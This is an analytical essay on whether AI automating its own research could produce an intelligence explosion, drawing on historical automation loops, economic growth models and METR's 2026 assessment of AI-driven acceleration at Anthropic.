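"Computer" used to be a job title. In the Second World War, a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one artillery shell. ENIAC, an early electronic computer finished in 1945, took about 30 seconds, which is about 2,400 times as fast. By the 1970s the job had almost disappeared.

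In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones says that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power thus doubled every two years for half a century, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti add in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it even though they use far more. Economists would expect this if the elasticity of substitution is below one.

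AlphaFold produced a similar leap in one part of biology. Its second version won a blind contest in predicting protein structures in November 2020, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about 35 per cent of them highly accurate, compared with the roughly 190,000 structures that laboratories had worked out in the previous half-century. DeepMind also used some of AlphaFold's own predictions to train it further, but this only improved its predictions about proteins. Knowing a protein's shape doesn't help anyone train a language model, so the results had close to zero relevance to AI research.

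Automated search for neural-network designs produced AI systems but automated little of the work of developing them. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had one neural network propose designs for others and rewarded it when a design did well at recognising images. After 12,800 designs and 28 days on 800 graphics chips, the best design had an error rate 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best existing network of a similar kind.

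Researchers soon cut the computation needed to search for neural network designs by a factor of about a thousand, but people still chose the building blocks. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a form of random search did about as well as the leading methods, which suggests that much of the skill lay in choosing the blocks. Meanwhile, people had invented the transformer, the source of most of the efficiency gains that researchers have traced in language models. The search automated too small a share (f) of AI research to change the pace of that research.

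### Compilers

A compiler translates code that people can read into the instructions a chip runs. Programmers used to write those instructions by hand. IBM's Fortran compiler of 1957 cut the number of statements they had to write to about a twentieth. In 1986 the computer scientist Fred Brooks credited high-level languages such as Fortran with making programmers at least five times as productive.

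If both figures are right, writing out instructions had taken about 84 per cent of programmers' time. Even a perfect compiler could have made them at most 6.3 times as productive, because they still had to decide what the program should do.

Compilers have also been applied to themselves. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, then used it to compile itself. A compiler that speeds up programs can speed itself up this way, but usually only once. Compiling a program must not change what it does, so the faster compiler produces the same code as before, just sooner.

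In *Recursion Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a compiler that could find more improvements if it had more time. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and it uses the time saved to search for more improvements. The second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent, the third to 24.8, and the total levels off at 25. Each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, so k, his measure of the return on reinvestment, is 0.2.

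Compilers improved slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that 36 years of research on optimisation had made programs about four times as fast, or 4 per cent faster each year, while hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year. Compilers had a larger effect by letting far more people write software, including the software that engineers use to design chips.

### Chip-design software

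Engineers drew Intel's first microprocessor, a 1971 chip with 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. During the 1970s they began to simulate circuits on computers before building them. By the late 1980s, programs could turn a written description of what a chip should do into a detailed circuit. This design software ran on each generation of chips and helped engineers design the next.

This loop neither died out nor took off, and transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year for decades. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky argued that a process that can improve other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself, and that progress at a human scale was very unlikely. Chips did progress at that scale, but people were doing much of the work, so the case is weak evidence about an AI that improves itself alone.

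Sustaining this steady pace required the 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. Design tools improved, but chips became more complex even faster. In the late 1990s the American industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that transistors per chip were growing by 58 per cent a year, while the number each designer could handle was growing by 21 per cent. At those rates, a new chip would need about 14 times as much design labour after ten years, unless engineers reused old designs. Companies also planned for a steady pace. From the early 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers agreed on roadmaps for what each generation of chips would need and when, and a design finished early still had to wait for a factory.

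Earlier automation gives some reason to doubt the network model, in which AI has to do only a fifth of chip research to sustain the loop. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines now do more than 85 per cent of the tasks in the computer and electronics industry, yet chip progress has not accelerated. Their figure includes factory work, so the comparison is loose, but I still suspect that measuring automation by the share of tasks machines do overstates the feedback.

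The strength of the loop depends on how much a one per cent improvement in computing speeds up research, which depends on computing's share of research costs. When e is below one, that share falls as computing gets cheaper. If computing made up 3 per cent of the cost of chip research, the same as its share of business income, an r of five would give a loop strength of only 0.15. A share of 15 per cent would give 0.75, still below the threshold of one.

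AlphaChip automated one of the remaining design steps, deciding where to place large components such as blocks of memory. Google researchers first described it in 2020, and reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it did in under six hours what took engineers months. Google has used it for three generations of its TPU chips. It placed 10 blocks in the first generation and 25 in the third, where its wiring was about 6 per cent shorter than in engineers' layouts. Google trains AI on these chips, so AI is helping to design the hardware used to train AI.

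The size of the gain is disputed. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older methods often did as well as AlphaChip or better. Google replied that the team had skipped the advance training that AlphaChip depends on. Even if Google is right, the gain is limited because placement is a small part of making a chip. If AlphaChip saved two months on a two-year project, the project would finish about 8 per cent sooner, which is another one-off gain.

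### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

None of these tools changed how it looked for improvements, but the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a program that did. His earlier program, AM, had started from set theory and rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code, guided by rules of thumb called heuristics. AM eventually stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the areas of mathematics it had reached. *EURISKO* (1983) describes Lenat's remedy, which was to have the program explore heuristics too.

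Getting a program to modify heuristics turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful mathematical concept often gives another. But the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always gave a useless or harmful rule. Lenat had to invent a language that split each heuristic into dozens of parts, so that small changes usually made sense. He conceived Eurisko in 1976 and later said that nothing good came out of it for the first five years.

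In 1981 Eurisko designed the fleet that won the American championship of Traveller, a space-combat game. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how it simulated battles, analysed the results and adjusted its ships. The winning fleet had a large number of stationary ships with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 after discovering that it could destroy its own ships. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that Eurisko also produced some novel designs for three-dimensional chip components.

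Eurisko improved some of its heuristics, for example by switching from investigating extreme cases to cases close to the extremes. But whenever it rewrote the code that controlled its search, it introduced bugs, because it had too little knowledge of programming. In one run it created a separate list of ideas to try in Traveller, ran out of them, and merged the list back into its general work on games a few days later.

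Lenat also did much of the work himself, including pruning bad heuristics, and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller win. Outsiders had little chance to check this estimate because, according to LessWrong, neither the code nor technical specifications were released before his death in 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that people have found the code in public archives.

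Yudkowsky concludes that a program's ability to rewrite itself isn't enough. He thinks Eurisko's improvements led to too few further improvements because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat thought it lacked ordinary knowledge, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of facts originally intended to assist Eurisko. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible, and argues in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

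Today's language models know far more than Eurisko did and can write working code, so its failure is weak evidence about what they could do. It's better evidence that early success can be misleading, since Eurisko revised its own methods and beat human champions but still ran out of improvements to make.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, try to measure what automation has contributed to the American economy. They split productivity growth into two parts:

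productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of costs × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

From 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Machines accounted for 35 per cent of costs and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the cost share by this difference gives about 1.3 points of growth a year. That leaves about −0.1 points for the baseline, which covers people getting better at each task and other sources such as better products. Nearly all the growth therefore came from improving machines.

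Replacing a person with a machine brings no gain at the moment of the switch, because companies switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves much faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would have held the economy back.

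The exact percentage is uncertain. It falls to 57 per cent if e is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the researchers' February talk, puts automation's contribution at "around half". To measure automation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. This gave an automated share of 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people almost disappears.

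The computer industry looks different from the economy as a whole. Its productivity grew by 12.8 per cent a year from 1987 to 2017, and freezing automation at its 1987 level would have removed at least 20 per cent of that growth. Most of the growth may still have come from something other than machines taking over more tasks.

### What happens if AI automates much more

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model at two speeds:

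| | Machines improve as in the whole economy | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, in percentage points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the slower version, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the faster one, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers are still changing. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise growth in the faster version to 13 per cent.

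As in the earlier models, growth explodes when the feedback strength is above one. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

(people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − e)) / economic growth

They assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, the economy grows by 3 per cent, and e is 0.3. The threshold is then an automation rate of about 1.75 per cent a year. Their historical estimate of 1.7 per cent is so close to this that a small error in ChatGPT's judgements could put the true rate on either side. Growth this close to the threshold would accelerate very slowly, though.

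They also consider what would happen if AI did all of the software industry's work with infinite productivity. Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, so total output would rise by about 2 per cent if e is 0.5, and by less if e is 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which is about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if e is 0.3.

These one-off gains don't include any effect better software could have on AI research. The full model includes research, but it uses a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, with an r of one third, so it can't represent AI advancing quickly while other fields stay slow. That is the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

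### Whether the past is a guide

Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest treating AI as the next stage of automation after steam, electricity and semiconductors. They say one advantage is that history can then inform forecasts about AI, though they acknowledge that this is an assumption. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion can point out that every earlier tool, however powerful, left people doing work that limited the pace of progress.

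Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that AI broke this pattern about a decade ago, when systems began to learn in ways that carried over between tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour about as well as people by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, a low elasticity of substitution (e) between human and machine work stops limiting growth once people are no longer the weak link.

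So far the evidence for such a break is thin. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reports that Hanson and Keller Scholl found no sign in data on all American jobs that deep learning had started an automation revolution. Their work predates today's language models, so it can't rule out a later break. But Bayesian Investor's forecast also extends the rapid progress on METR's computer tasks to physical work, where the record is less encouraging. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known driverless race in 2005.

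Yudkowsky objects to any argument from precedent because each side can always find a different past case to compare AI with. He calls this "reference class tennis" in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*. He prefers to examine the mechanism. Agriculture, science and computers all helped people discover more, but none let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use what it learns to improve its own ability to learn.

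In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and wanted to build tools for making better tools, hadn't pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make people 10 per cent better at such work. Hanson thought this far too low for modern office work, but Yudkowsky was counting only gains that go into building better tools, which can be very small even when a tool transforms an office.

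*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard economic models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Charles Jones agrees that growth could accelerate a great deal, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon that will happen. In Tadepalli's baseline, better software removes 69 per cent of the remaining human work in AI research every year, about 16 times the fastest rate Jones and Tonetti found in any industry.

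The historical cases are good evidence that a closed loop can run for decades without accelerating, and that very large gains on one task may barely change the pace of a whole field. They are also a reason to doubt predictions of an explosion based on a single impressive tool, such as one that designs chips or proves theorems. They can't show that progress would stay steady if AI took over all of AI research, because people kept some of the essential work in every case.

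Jones and Tonetti's model also shows the limits of history as a guide. They ran the slower version under three assumptions about the last human tasks: that machines eventually do all of them, that machines get ever closer to doing all of them but never do, and that a few per cent always need people. Growth eventually explodes under the first assumption and falls to a low rate under the third, yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

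## Whether automated coding and research are speeding up AI development

Programming is probably the specialised field that AI has automated most, and it is much closer to AI research than mathematics or biology is. AI researchers need code for almost everything they do, from preparing data to running experiments. If automating one field can speed up AI development, the effect should be easiest to find in programming.

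### From more code to faster research

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers wrote a fifth of that themselves, they were still writing about 1.6 times as much as before. Most of Claude's code therefore added to what engineers already produced rather than replacing it, and some of it was probably work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand.

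Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. METR concludes in a note, based on the same figure, that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive.

Faster coding doesn't always mean people finish their work sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. Those tools are long out of date, but companies still see a large gap between writing code and completing a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents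 succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Anthropic rated Claude as having led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, points out that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work in Anthropic's chart but completed none of it autonomously.

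The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before with an earlier model, Mythos 5. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller gain. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The surveys covered different companies and models, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to take the twelvefold figure literally.

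| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | over 80% | Deciding what to build and checking that it works |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Research work that Claude leads | 26% | Human supervision, and the other 74% |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 times | Errors of self-assessment, and waits for experiments |
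| Pace of improvement in AI models | about 1.9 times the earlier rate | Tasks that are hard to define or grade |

The last row is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion, and it comes from an outside assessment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed public attempt to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

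*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, contains the longest public extracts. They show that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, computing power used in training, and spending on AI agents.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models improve about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

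Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and thezvi says the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. This may help explain why Epoch's public index stayed close to its usual trend up to September.

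Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on less clearly defined work, including much of the judgement that research requires, may not have sped up as much.

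The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Reasonable alternatives give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration and make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.4 too low.

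### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, that figure falls to about 1.3.

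Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. The public version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

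Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says explaining what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

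The staff surveys add little independent support. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In November METR called the new surveys hard to interpret and treated them only as consistent with a doubling.

Anthropic's own statements during 2026 moved towards METR's conclusion:

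- In August its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version called it plausible that the overall effect did exceed two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.
- In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.
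- In November its filing for a stock market listing said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this threshold is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

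The September finding and METR's estimate conflict less than they seem to. METR says that progress has roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, it has not doubled progress by itself. METR also had later data, including scores from a model that Anthropic finished training in September or October. A few months may also be too short to call any rate sustained.

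### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

Cotra uses a three-step calculation to argue that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI development, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

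Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more computing power for experiments takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers must now be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

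She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The match is weak confirmation, because her second step assumes that labour can substitute fairly easily for scarce experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish. If labour is a poorer substitute, even a tenfold gain would not double progress, and METR would have to be wrong about the doubling or its cause.

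Naam doubts that AI is close to running research alone. He uses OpenAI's data from the first seven months of 2026, in which AI completed about 80 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 15 minutes. Extrapolating from general test scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed as often on tasks of about four hours, which are 16 times as long. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that this gap widened between June and October.

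Naam's comparison is strong evidence against inferring research ability directly from test scores. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting people, and an assistant that often needs correcting can still save a researcher a lot of time. But an explosion driven by AI with little human help would require the long stretches of unassisted work that Naam finds missing. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

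### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires the product of three quantities to exceed one:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI improvement gained from better algorithms > 1

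The parameter r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is set at about one because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Based on the historical relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch index, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency should add about 4.5 points to a model's score.

The least certain of the three quantities is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity. With the other two fixed, the condition holds if the increase is at least 15 per cent. At that rate, the 4.5 points added by a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, which would then double efficiency again.

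Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at no more than about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. The researchers assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of 3.7 Sonnet and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as an Anthropic survey reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency leads to a little over half of another doubling.

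So the feedback was not yet strong enough, even though the calculation ignored limits on computing power and used a survey figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

Naam's estimate is less favourable to an explosion. He wrote in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this on current data, which he says need to be better. He expects returns to keep diminishing without a major conceptual breakthrough, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

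The two estimates differ less than they seem to. If labour makes up a third of research effort, roughly researchers' share of the cost of developing a model, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent for each point on the index. This is a fifth of what the condition requires, and at the lower end of Naam's range. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far gains in labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

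Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback has been getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. An average taken since February 2025 could be much lower than the current value.

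But some of the recent gain may come from using more computing to run AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't keep growing at this rate for long. If the speed-up comes largely from moving chips to coding agents, it will end when companies have no more chips to move.

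### One doubling or many

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose each doubling of efficiency leads to half of another doubling. Each doubling produced by new staff and chips then leads to a further half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of two doublings. Progress settles at twice its old pace as long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, but it does not keep accelerating. METR's figure of 1.9 is about what such a loop would produce.

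If the pace doubles once and stays there, ten years of progress take five, and the next ten years of progress take another five. If the pace doubles again every year, the first ten years of progress take only two and a half:

| Time since the first doubling | Years of old-pace progress if the pace doubles once | If the pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 |
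| 3 years | 6 | 14 |
| 5 years | 10 | 62 |

The two are identical after one year, which is about the period METR's assessment covers. Cotra still considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed researchers up more and more, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR partly supports her view. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, and warns of a significant risk of faster acceleration. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

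The acceleration could also fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model development and then runs out of improvements to make. For example, if the code that runs a model uses a chip at half its possible efficiency, better code can at most double the model's speed.

METR could repeat its measurement in October 2027 to help distinguish a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration. If AI had given progress a one-time boost, Anthropic's models would still be improving at about 1.9 times the rate before October 2025. If the pace were doubling every year, they would be improving at close to four times that rate. A result of 2.5 would not clearly distinguish the two, because it lies within the first estimate's confidence interval. A fall towards one would suggest that the speedup in 2026 was temporary.

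Even a figure of four would not be enough by itself. Growth in staff and computing power would have to account for little of the increase, and the acceleration would have to be clear in other companies' models, where it is so far much weaker, and appear in work that is hard to grade. Measuring this may be more difficult by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, already find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.
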